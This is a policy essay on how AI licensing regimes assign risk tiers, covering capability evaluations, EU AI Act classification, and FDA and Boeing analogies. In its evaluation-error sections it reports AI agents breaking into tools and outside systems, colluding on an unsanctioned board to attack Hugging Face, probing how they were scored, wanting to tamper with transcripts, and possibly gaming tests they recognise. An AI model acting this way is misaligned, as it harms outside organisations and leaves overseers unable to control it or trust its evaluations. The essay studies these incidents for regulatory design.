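The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has proposed two tiered systems. One, set out in a table (Future of Life Institute, 2023), borrowed Anthropic's level names and added legal duties. ASL-2 systems would need registration before training and government safety audits before deployment. ASL-3 systems would need approval of a safety plan before training, and then approval of an assessment showing the risk of major harm was below a set limit. For ASL-4 systems, an international agency would have to certify a formal proof of safety.

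Each of the upper two levels has a compute trigger, 10^26 operations for ASL-3 and 10^27 for ASL-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy (SSP)* (2023) specifies that either compute or capability is enough to place a model in a level. The rule therefore covers small, efficient models with dangerous capabilities, but it also covers large harmless ones. Model B, with 2 × 10^26 operations and no dangerous skill, would be in ASL-3.

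The institute's 2025 version mostly drops compute as a criterion. It sets a system's tier by counting how many of autonomy, generality and intelligence the system is strong in. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is strong only in intelligence, so it belongs in Risk Tier 1 and needs a safety audit before deployment. The institute put o3 in Tier 2 for its generality and intelligence. A system strong in all three is in Tier 3, and its developer must prove mathematically that it is controllable. Systems trained with more than 10^27 operations, or running at more than 10^20 operations a second, are in Tier 4 and are banned until countries agree to lift the cap.

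The count is a rough guide to danger. A narrow tool that designs viruses better than any human expert would score one out of three and share a tier with AlphaFold, although METR's template specifically excludes such tools from light treatment. The upper tiers would also be much stricter now than they looked in February 2025. Frontier models now carry out long tasks on their own, so many would be in Tier 3, which requires proof that nobody can supply for a large language model. If the largest training run passed 10^26 operations in February 2025 and has grown fivefold a year since, it passed 10^27 around July 2026 and would be illegal.

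Suppose Heron answers questions at expert level, gives substantial help with weapons, and can't act for long without a person directing it. The proposals would treat it very differently.

| Proposal | Trigger | Heron's position |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | Compute up to medium concern, then capability | High concern; needs permits |
| Center for AI Policy, 2025 | $1 billion in training spending | Exempt |
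| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Compute or capability | ASL-3; needs approval before training and deployment |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Autonomy, generality and intelligence, with a compute cap | Tier 2; needs registration and approval before deployment |

A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, uses capability to narrow its scope. It lists signs of a large developer, such as more than $500 million a year in AI research spending or AI revenue, and separately requires that the company develop or control systems capable enough to pose a material risk of harm to others. This would exempt a rich company whose models are harmless, which the institute's 2023 rule does not do. But a small company with a model like Heron could be exempted because of its size before anyone tested the model.

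## How evaluation errors become tier errors

Under capability tiers, a test result determines how strict a developer's other duties are. If a dangerous model tests as harmless, its developer may protect the weights less, answer to fewer people inside the company and face fewer outside checks, so one mistaken result can weaken all three kinds of protection. The strength of this objection to tiers depends on how often evaluations are wrong and whether they overstate or understate a model's capabilities.

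### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability by giving it good tools, clear instructions, and enough time and attempts. An evaluator who does this badly will usually put the model in too light a tier, because a model can easily fail a task it is capable of but will rarely complete a long task by luck.

The number of attempts a model gets at each task can decide its tier. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks that count success differently. Some allow one attempt per task, while OpenAI's simulated network attacks allow 16. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts at every task, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. Under the Center for AI Policy's 80% rule, the model would be far below the threshold with one attempt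 and just above it with 16. A law that names a benchmark and a score also has to specify the number of attempts.

An evaluator who runs only a few trials can also miss a capability altogether. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. If the true success rate is 30%, an evaluator who makes only three attempts will see no successes about a third of the time.

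Outside evaluators often have little time to do better. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its release. It ran a few of its own tests but relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. A licensing agency could demand more access than a voluntary evaluator gets, but it would still need people who know how to use that access.

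### Tests that models have outgrown

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. To place a model in a tier with lighter requirements, a regulator needs evidence that the model's ability falls below the threshold for stricter ones, and a saturated benchmark can't provide it.

In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on the model's abilities from the results. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and a little extra evidence from Anthropic.

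Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview shows how a model can get a clear result on one measure and an unclear one on another. Anthropic had claimed a leap in finding software flaws and in building exploits, which are ways to attack through a known flaw.

| | Building exploits | Finding flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | About 15 benchmarks combined into one scale | Counts of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations |
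| Result | About 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) | 142% above the 2025 baseline in April, 262% in May |
| Main difficulty | Older benchmarks were nearly saturated | Spending on the search rose sharply at the same time |
| Epoch AI's conclusion | A major advance | Very capable, but the size of the advance is unclear |

Some observers thought Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because several early comparisons used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. Harder benchmarks released later, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed a large gap. A regulator that sorted the two models with the older tests could have put them in the same tier.

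No unsaturated benchmark measures how well a model finds flaws in source code, so Epoch AI had to rely on results from actual use. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations that used Mythos Preview to search their software for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding. In curl, which is heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A law triggered by "hacking ability" would have to specify which of the two skills counts.

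A benchmark's highest achievable score may also be well below 100%. ExploitGym contains 898 flaws, but its creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of them allow the kind of attack it scores. A perfect model would therefore score about 65%, and a law that set the threshold for the heavy tier at 80% would never place a model in that tier.

When models saturate the tests, developers rely on judgement. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of whether it could work autonomously, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to rule out that the model could automate AI research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools,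 and the lowest available answer was "<50% chance". Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic followed up only with those five, and one of them never directly gave the lowest answer.

An answer of "less than 50%" is of little use for assigning a tier, because heavy safeguards can be justified at a chance of only 2%, and the survey could not distinguish 1% from 49%.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It relied largely on its own test results and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A regulator that assigns tiers before release can't wait for evidence from public use.

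### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked a choice it made to its treating the situation as a test. For three other recent models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

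The audits measure how a model behaves, but most proposed tiers depend on what it can do, so the 43% is not an error rate for tiers. A model can't fake an ability it lacks, so recognising a capability test can distort the result only if the model holds back, which would make its score too low and put it in too lenient a tier.

Tests of conduct are more exposed to evaluation errors. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise at the UK AI Security Institute. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models realised they were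 in a test. Under a regime that took conduct into account, the improvement would support a lighter tier only if it came from better training, and running the same test again wouldn't show whether it did.

### Capability added after the test

A test result describes a model as it was on the day of the test, which was the other reason for the confusion over Mythos Preview. Some evaluators had tested an early internal version that was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one in April. If a regulator had assigned a tier based on the early version, that tier would have been out of date before anyone outside the company used the model.

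The same thing can happen after release, through further training, better tools or longer reasoning. Anthropic tried to allow for this in its survey by asking about the next three months, but METR doubted that employees could judge the upper limits of a model they had spent little time with.

Regular retesting limits the error without removing it. If a regulator retests every six months and a model becomes dangerous at a random moment between two tests, the model spends an average of three months in the wrong tier. Each retest could also miss the change. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risk than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. Such assessments would also help with assigning tiers, because they would cover upgrades and models that only the company's staff use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026)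 already covered an unreleased system, Model 2, alongside Mythos 5.

### Results that arrive after training

Security that a model needs during training can't wait for a test of the finished model. OpenAI faced this problem with Astra, which it was still developing in August. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said it "cannot rule out" critical hacking capabilities. OpenAI then paused some internal work on the model to add stricter safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, so Astra may have needed them before there was any evidence that it did. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described the evidence as preliminary.

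Some of the danger arises during training. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explanatory website, quotes an OpenAI technical report on two training runs in May 2026. In the first, an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) had a spreadsheet exercise that linked to online files it could not open, and it tried to reach them by breaking into one of the few software tools available to it. Four days later, an agent in the second run left a message asking other agents for a missing file. Neither run was a capability evaluation, and a tier based on such an evaluation could not have set the security for either run.

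#### Containing the test

The July incident at OpenAI began as a test of hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. About 700 took part in a several-day attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

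The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. The incident was therefore a measurement problem as well as a security failure, because a score means little once the model has found out how to get it. At least 20% of the agents also expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, which evaluators rely on to see what a model did.

Incidents like OpenAI's also happened at Anthropic, whose *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. They also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released models. This is normal in such tests, because the safeguards would hide the ability that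 evaluators want to measure.

A dangerous model may therefore be least protected while its developer is still testing whether it is dangerous. A regulator can base containment requirements on information available before testing, such as training compute or the previous model's results, or require strong containment for every licensee.

Anthropic was also slow to find out what had happened. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. A fourth, which occurred in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, was discovered in August, when staff were collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic had therefore published its February report on the risks of Opus 4.6 about six months before it knew of this incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

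### How much a reassuring result is worth

In its August report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend.) Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly light and was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

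Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less weight to its safeguards and training methods. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment.

That doubt about the methods matters more to a regulator than the agreement does. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of models are dangerous and that an assessment always rates harmless models "low". If it also rates 80% of dangerous models "low", the chance that a model rated "low" is dangerous is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.90), or about 8%. If it rates only 5% of dangerous models "low", the chance falls to about 0.6%. If the light tier requires a chance below 2%, the first assessment would leave the model in the heavy tier and the second would justify the light one,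 even though both reports would reach the same conclusion.

More access doesn't always settle the question. In November, after Anthropic had shown it extensive private data, METR published a second review, covering a different part of the August report. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risks were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. If a law had used that threshold as a trigger, the models could have faced light or heavy requirements depending on whose assessment the regulator accepted.

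METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep competitors from learning from it. Other developers and the public could not have checked a tier based on that evidence.

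These problems are worse for some dangers than for others. A tier for hacking ability can at least start from something measurable. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR employees who investigated the July incident, writes in a personal capacity that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that when a model does well on companies' alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training just taught it to game them.

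### When uniform strict rules do better

Whether these errors justify giving up tiers depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Take a regime with one strict and one light set of duties, and let

- p be the share of models that are dangerous;
- b be the share of dangerous models that the test puts in the light tier (under-classification);
- a be the share of harmless models that it puts in the strict tier (over-classification);
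- H be the expected loss from applying light rules to a dangerous model, minus the money those rules save;
- K be the cost of applying strict rules to a harmless model.

Both designs apply strict rules to the dangerous models that the test identifies, so those costs cancel out. The remaining expected loss per model under tiers is pbH + (1 − p)aK. If every model gets strict rules, nothing dangerous gets light ones, but every harmless model bears the full cost, and the loss is (1 − p)K. Uniform strict rules are better when

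pbH > (1 − p)(1 − a)K.

Suppose p is 0.1 and a and b are both 0.2. Of 100 models, 10 are dangerous and the test misses 2 of them. It also puts 18 of the 90 harmless models in the strict tier. The total loss is 2H + 18K under tiers and 90K under uniform strict rules, so uniform rules are better if H is more than 36 times K. These numbers are invented, and changing them changes that threshold considerably.

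| Case | p | a | b | Uniform strict rules are better if H is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 36K |
| The test misses half of the dangerous models | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 14.4K |
| The test misses one in twenty | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 144K |
| Half of all models are dangerous | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4K |
| One model in a hundred is dangerous | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 396K |

The share of models that are dangerous matters as much as the quality of the test. The case for uniform strict rules therefore weakens as a compute threshold ages and covers more models that are well behind the frontier.

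Little is known about K, but OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). For a harmless model with a computing bill of $50 million, similar monitoring would cost $10 million. If K were only that $10 million, uniform rules would be better in the starting case if H were above $360 million, and a 1% chance of $50 billion in damage would be enough. But K also includes staff, delay and the value of products that never reach customers, so the true break-even point is higher.

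A legislature could also give every model light rules, with a loss of pH. In the starting case, tiers are better than light rules for all when H is more than 2.25 times K, so they are the best of the three designs when H is between 2.25K and 36K.

The formula makes several simplifications that could change the result. It treats danger as all or nothing and leaves out the cost of testing. It assumes that errors are independent, although one bad test could misplace every model from several developers at once. It also assumes that developers don't game the tests, although gaming would raise b.

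The most doubtful assumption is that strict rules work equally well however many licensees they cover. Suppose that a small agency has to inspect all 100 models under uniform rules and, because it is stretched, fails to prevent 20% of the harm that dangerous models would do under light rules. The total loss is then 2H + 90K under uniform rules and 2H + 18K under tiers, so uniform rules are worse whatever the value of H. Anyone who prefers uniform strict rules because tests are unreliable therefore needs to show that the agency can enforce those rules.

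### Replies to the objection

Supporters of tiers can point out that a test only has to sort models roughly. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview is 3 to 13 months ahead of the trend. That is precise enough for a rule based on whether a model is ahead of the trend, but not for one that draws the line at six months. Rough sorting also works for old, weak models, which cheap tests can clear, but it works badly at the frontier, where METR could not establish an upper bound with its 38 hardest tasks and where a mistake would do the most harm.

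A regulator can also put doubtful cases in the strict tier, as OpenAI in effect did with Astra. Suppose this cuts b from 0.2 to 0.05 but raises a from 0.2 to 0.6, because many harmless models are hard to clear. With p still at 0.1, the loss under the cautious tiers is 0.5H + 54K per 100 models.

| H | Original tiers | Cautious tiers | Uniform strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10K | 38K | 59K | 90K |
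| 36K | 90K | 72K | 90K |
| 50K | 118K | 79K | 90K |
| 100K | 218K | 104K | 90K |

The cautious version is the cheapest of the three when H is between 24K and 72K. It doubles the level of harm at which uniform strict rules become worthwhile, without any improvement in the test. But it depends on evaluators recognising which cases are doubtful. The doubt is obvious when a benchmark is saturated, but easy to miss when evaluators have failed to draw out a model's full capabilities, because the model may just look weak.

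The strongest reply to the objection is that uniform regimes, such as the 2024 Senate bill, also rely on evaluations for release decisions. A model whose danger the test missed would reach the public under either design, so the harm from its release can't count in favour of uniform rules. H should include only the harm that the other duties would have prevented, such as theft of the weights or an escape during internal use. If such harms make up half of the total, uniform strict rules are better in the starting case only when the total exceeds 72K, instead of 36K.

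The rest of the objection concerns duties that would not otherwise need a test, especially securing model weights and containing experiments.

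## Who assigns the tier: the developer or the regulator

Someone has to compare each model or developer with the trigger and assign it a tier. Who does this matters mainly when the evidence is ambiguous, because different assessors may then choose different tiers.

### Four procedures

Take Heron, the model from the earlier example, which needs 3 × 10^25 operations and may be able to help someone build a weapon.

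Under self-classification, Heron's developer compares the model with published criteria, records its reasons and follows the rules for the tier it has chosen. The regulator checks the decision later, if at all. Under California's SB 53, developers use their own financial accounts to determine whether they count as large. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's wider approach, in which developers design their own risk practices and government bodies can verify what they report.

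Under a notification procedure, the developer still assigns the tier first, but it must send the regulator its evidence by a deadline, and the regulator can overrule the assignment.

Under third-party classification, the regulator licenses assessors and the developer hires one. The assessor tests Heron and certifies its tier, and the regulator supervises the assessors instead of the models. The FRONTIER Act's independent verification organizations would not assign tiers, since they would judge a developer's precautions after the developer's accounts had determined its tier.

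If the regulator classifies first, the developer submits its evidence and cannot begin training or release the model until the regulator has assigned a tier.

| Procedure | Who decides first | What the regulator does | If the regulator is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-classification | Developer | Checks some decisions later | Nobody notices wrong tiers |
| Notification | Developer | Reviews each notice and can overrule it | Depends on which duties apply during the review |
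| Third party | Licensed assessor | Licenses and supervises assessors | Poor assessors keep working |
| Regulator first | Regulator | Reviews every model | Developers wait |

The law has to specify what happens while a decision is pending. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would require a government evaluation before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that a developer could release its model anyway if the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation missed its evaluation deadline, and that the center couldn't block a release even if it finished in time.

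Suppose developers submit three models a month and the agency can evaluate two. If developers can release models once the review deadline passes, a third of the models reach the public unevaluated. If they have to wait for an evaluation, 12 models are in the queue after a year, and the next applicant waits six months.

### How the EU classifies general-purpose models

The EU AI Act doesn't require a licence, but its procedure for deciding which models are subject to heavier duties is the most detailed of any AI law in force. Its upper tier covers models with "systemic risk". *Article 52*, from the European Commission's copy of the Act's text as amended in July 2026, sets out the procedure, and the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how officials intend to apply it.

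1. Before the main training run, the provider (usually the developer) estimates how much compute the model will take.
2. If the total will exceed the 10^25 threshold, the provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of knowing this. It reports the figure and how it arrived at it.
3. In the same notice, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.
4. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument and gives reasons. Before a rejection, the provider can see a draft and respond.
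5. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk and keeps it up to date.

Heron would pass 10^25 operations about 58 days into its 174-day training run. Its developer would have to notify the Commission before then, because it knows the planned total before training starts.

The provider has the burden of proof. It can submit benchmark scores, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished, but the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the upper tier. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens would therefore not help Heron's developer avoid the heavier duties. The duties continue while the Commission considers the provider's argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

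This procedure limits how much depends on capability evaluations, because Heron stays in the upper tier unless its test results get it out.

However, the guidelines measure a model against the frontier. A provider can succeed by showing that its model does not "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. Heron's compute is far below that of the largest models of 2026, so its developer might have a good argument that the model is behind the frontier, even if Heron could coach a novice through making a pathogen.

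#### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can correct a mistaken exemption by designating the model for the upper tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers criteria such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users, so it can designate a model that is below the compute threshold or whose provider has received an exemption. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after each refusal. A model designated by mistake could therefore spend at least half a year in the upper tier.

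The Commission has to find out about a small model before it can designate it, and a provider below the threshold has no duty to notify. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists some possible sources of information, such as the panel of 60 independent experts and the reporting channels that the Commission's AI Office has opened for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other companies' models.

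Companies that modify someone else's model may also have to classify it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, the law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that a modifier becomes the provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Heron, that would be more than 10^25 operations, so a company that fine-tuned it for a few hours would not have to report anything.

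#### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models and order corrective measures, and it can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their heavier duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, takes the requests as a sign that the Office expects companies to have already checked which tier they are in.

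Access to documents and models may not be enough to check a provider's argument. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This would be useful in disputes over tiers, because a provider that stops testing early will probably understate its model's capabilities.

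### The EU's self-assessed exemption

The Act also classifies AI systems by what people use them for, and providers have much more control over this classification. It lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants and marking exams. A provider whose system has a listed use can still decide that it isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm, for example if it only converts CVs into a standard format. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the rule, which requires the provider to document its assessment. The provider doesn't need anyone's agreement before it starts selling the system.

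National authorities can review a provider's assessment that its system is not high-risk. Under *Article 80* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), an authority with sufficient reason to doubt that assessment must evaluate the system, and if it finds that the system is high-risk, it must order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements. A provider that doesn't comply in time faces a fine, as does one that misclassified its system to avoid the requirements, even if it later complies.

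The Act requires providers that exempt themselves to register their systems in an EU database, so that authorities know who they are. The Commission tried to drop this requirement in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 package of amendments. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the requirement remains, but providers will have to submit less information. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Without registration, authorities would have had to rely on complaints and accidents to find the systems they most needed to check.

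The same amendments gave providers somewhat more influence over a different classification, that of AI used as a safety component of a regulated product. Such AI can be high-risk, and whether it has a safety function now depends on its provider's intended purpose. But AI also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, so a provider can't avoid the tier just by describing the product differently.

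Nobody yet knows how well self-classification will work, because the amendments delayed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on classification. Two older product regimes have a longer record.

### Medical devices and the comparison route

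The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts types of medical device into three classes. Most Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, can go on sale without FDA review. Class III devices, which include many implants such as pacemakers, usually require proof of safety and effectiveness before sale. For most Class II devices, the manufacturer files a notice, called a 510(k), in which it argues that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The FDA has to agree before the manufacturer can sell the product.

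A new kind of medical device with no equivalent on the market goes by default into Class III, the most strictly regulated tier, though its maker can ask the FDA to move it down. A cautious AI regulator might treat a model it cannot assess in much the same way.

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office reported that some Class III devices were still reaching the market through the lighter review route. They were correctly classified but didn't get the scrutiny that was supposed to come with their class. The FDA had allowed this for certain older types until it either reclassified them or required full approval, and it had not finished doing so more than 30 years after Congress created the system. Between 2003 and 2007 it cleared 228 of the 342 Class III submissions it reviewed this way.

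The 510(k) route's other weakness is that it compares a new device with an older one that may never have been properly assessed, in which case their similarity proves little. An Institute of Medicine committee concluded in 2011 that the route was not designed to establish whether a device was safe and effective.

Small differences can also add up across a chain of comparisons. DePuy's ASR XL metal-on-metal hip reached the US market through a 510(k) in 2005, and the company recalled it in 2010 after many of the implants failed early. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the implant's chain back through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades.

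AI developers already use a similar shortcut when they skip a full evaluation because a new model scores lower than one they have tested. That is reasonable for a single comparison with a fully evaluated model. But if a regulator let each new model score up to two points above the last one it cleared, then after ten releases a model could score 20 points higher than the only fully evaluated one. If the regulator always compared new models with the fully evaluated one, the gap could not exceed two points.

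### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers do part of its certification work. Boeing employees in an authorised unit could check on the agency's behalf that a design met the rules.

Aircraft designers classify each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, depending on how bad its effects would be. The class determines how rare the failure has to be. Under FAA guidance, a major failure should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours and a hazardous one no more than once in 10 million, so a hazardous failure wrongly classified as major can be 100 times as frequent as it should be.

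The 737 MAX had a flight-control program, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving part of the tail. Boeing classified an unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counteract it. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

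The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, examined Boeing's assumption in a September 2019 report. Boeing had tested how pilots responded to an unintended MCAS activation without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, reviewed the certification process in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to AVweb's *Review Panel*, the panel found that the FAA had delegated too much and that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function.

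Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), an aviation blog article that draws on the panel's report, argues that a change in how pilots had to respond should alone have raised the failure's classification to hazardous. On earlier Boeing aircraft, a pilot could stop a runaway tail surface by moving the control column. MCAS overrode that cutoff, so a MAX pilot also had to use the electric trim switches within the same three seconds.

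The panel also found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's proposed certification work properly, and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some employees who did delegated work (AINonline, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). A regulator can safely delegate routine classifications only if it understands a system well enough to know which ones are routine.

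Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful during development, increasing how far it could move the tail surface in one activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers did not. An AI developer could make the same mistake by improving a model after assigning its tier and telling only some of the regulator's staff.

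In 2020 Congress restricted the FAA's ability to delegate oversight of critical new design features until the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. A comparable rule in AI licensing would let developers apply the tier criteria themselves but require the regulator to approve assumptions that could change the tier, such as how much help a novice would need to use a model's answers.

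### Incentives to choose a light tier

Developers know the most about their models, but they have an incentive to classify them in a light tier because it saves them money. Fines can counter that incentive if they are large enough and the regulator detects enough misclassifications. Suppose a developer saves S by misclassifying its model, the regulator finds out with probability q, and the fine is F. If only money matters to the developer, it gains on average from misclassifying when S > qF.

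Under the EU's rules for providers of general-purpose models, a provider with a turnover of €10 billion risks a maximum fine of €300 million. If the regulator audits one model in ten and the light tier saves €20 million, the provider's expected fine for misclassifying its model is €30 million, so it would do better to classify the model correctly. For a young laboratory with no turnover, the maximum fine is €15 million and the expected fine is €1.5 million. The laboratory would gain by misclassifying its model even if the regulator caught every case, because the fine would still be less than the €20 million saved.

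A licensing regime has a better deterrent, because the regulator can stop a laboratory from releasing its model by suspending its licence. The EU's power to order corrective measures can have a similar effect on a provider that needs the European market.

Registers raise q because inspectors can use them to choose which decisions to check. Audits should include some light-tier models picked at random, since a regulator that only follows up suspicious cases will miss models that look weak because their developers tested them badly. But fines for deliberate misclassification do little to prevent honest mistakes, and Boeing's assumption about pilots would have been just as dangerous if everyone involved had believed it.

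Outside assessors may also favour a light tier if they depend on developers' fees, like the auditors Bullock worries about. Suppose each assessor has a 20% chance of putting a particular dangerous model in the light tier, and their errors are independent. If the developer can hire three and submit only the most favourable result, the chance of a wrong classification rises to 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49%. A law can prevent this by requiring developers to disclose every assessment they commission, or by having the regulator choose the assessor and collect the fee.

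Assessors also have to be competent. The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on this and published a report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, on the qualifications and independence outside evaluators should have.

### Whether regulators have the staff

Regulators have no financial interest in assigning a light tier, but they have few staff. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. At best, the safety team had little more than one person for each model that Epoch AI had counted above the EU threshold a year earlier. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an advocacy group, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most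 capable models.

Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) reports that the Commission expects about 40 more positions in the two teams during 2027. That would be an increase of more than half, but it depends on the EU budget. Under the July amendments, the Commission should give the Office enough permanent technical experts, but the amendments don't set a number.

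The US proposals vary more. The June draft of the Great American AI Act authorised $100 million a year for three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and let it pay technical experts above the usual government pay scale. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, moved most of the work to a new under secretary of commerce, a post the bill creates in one line of its definitions. It authorised no money for the office and gave it no special hiring powers. Yet the under secretary would have had 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, set up confidential reporting and establish a licensing system for verifiers.

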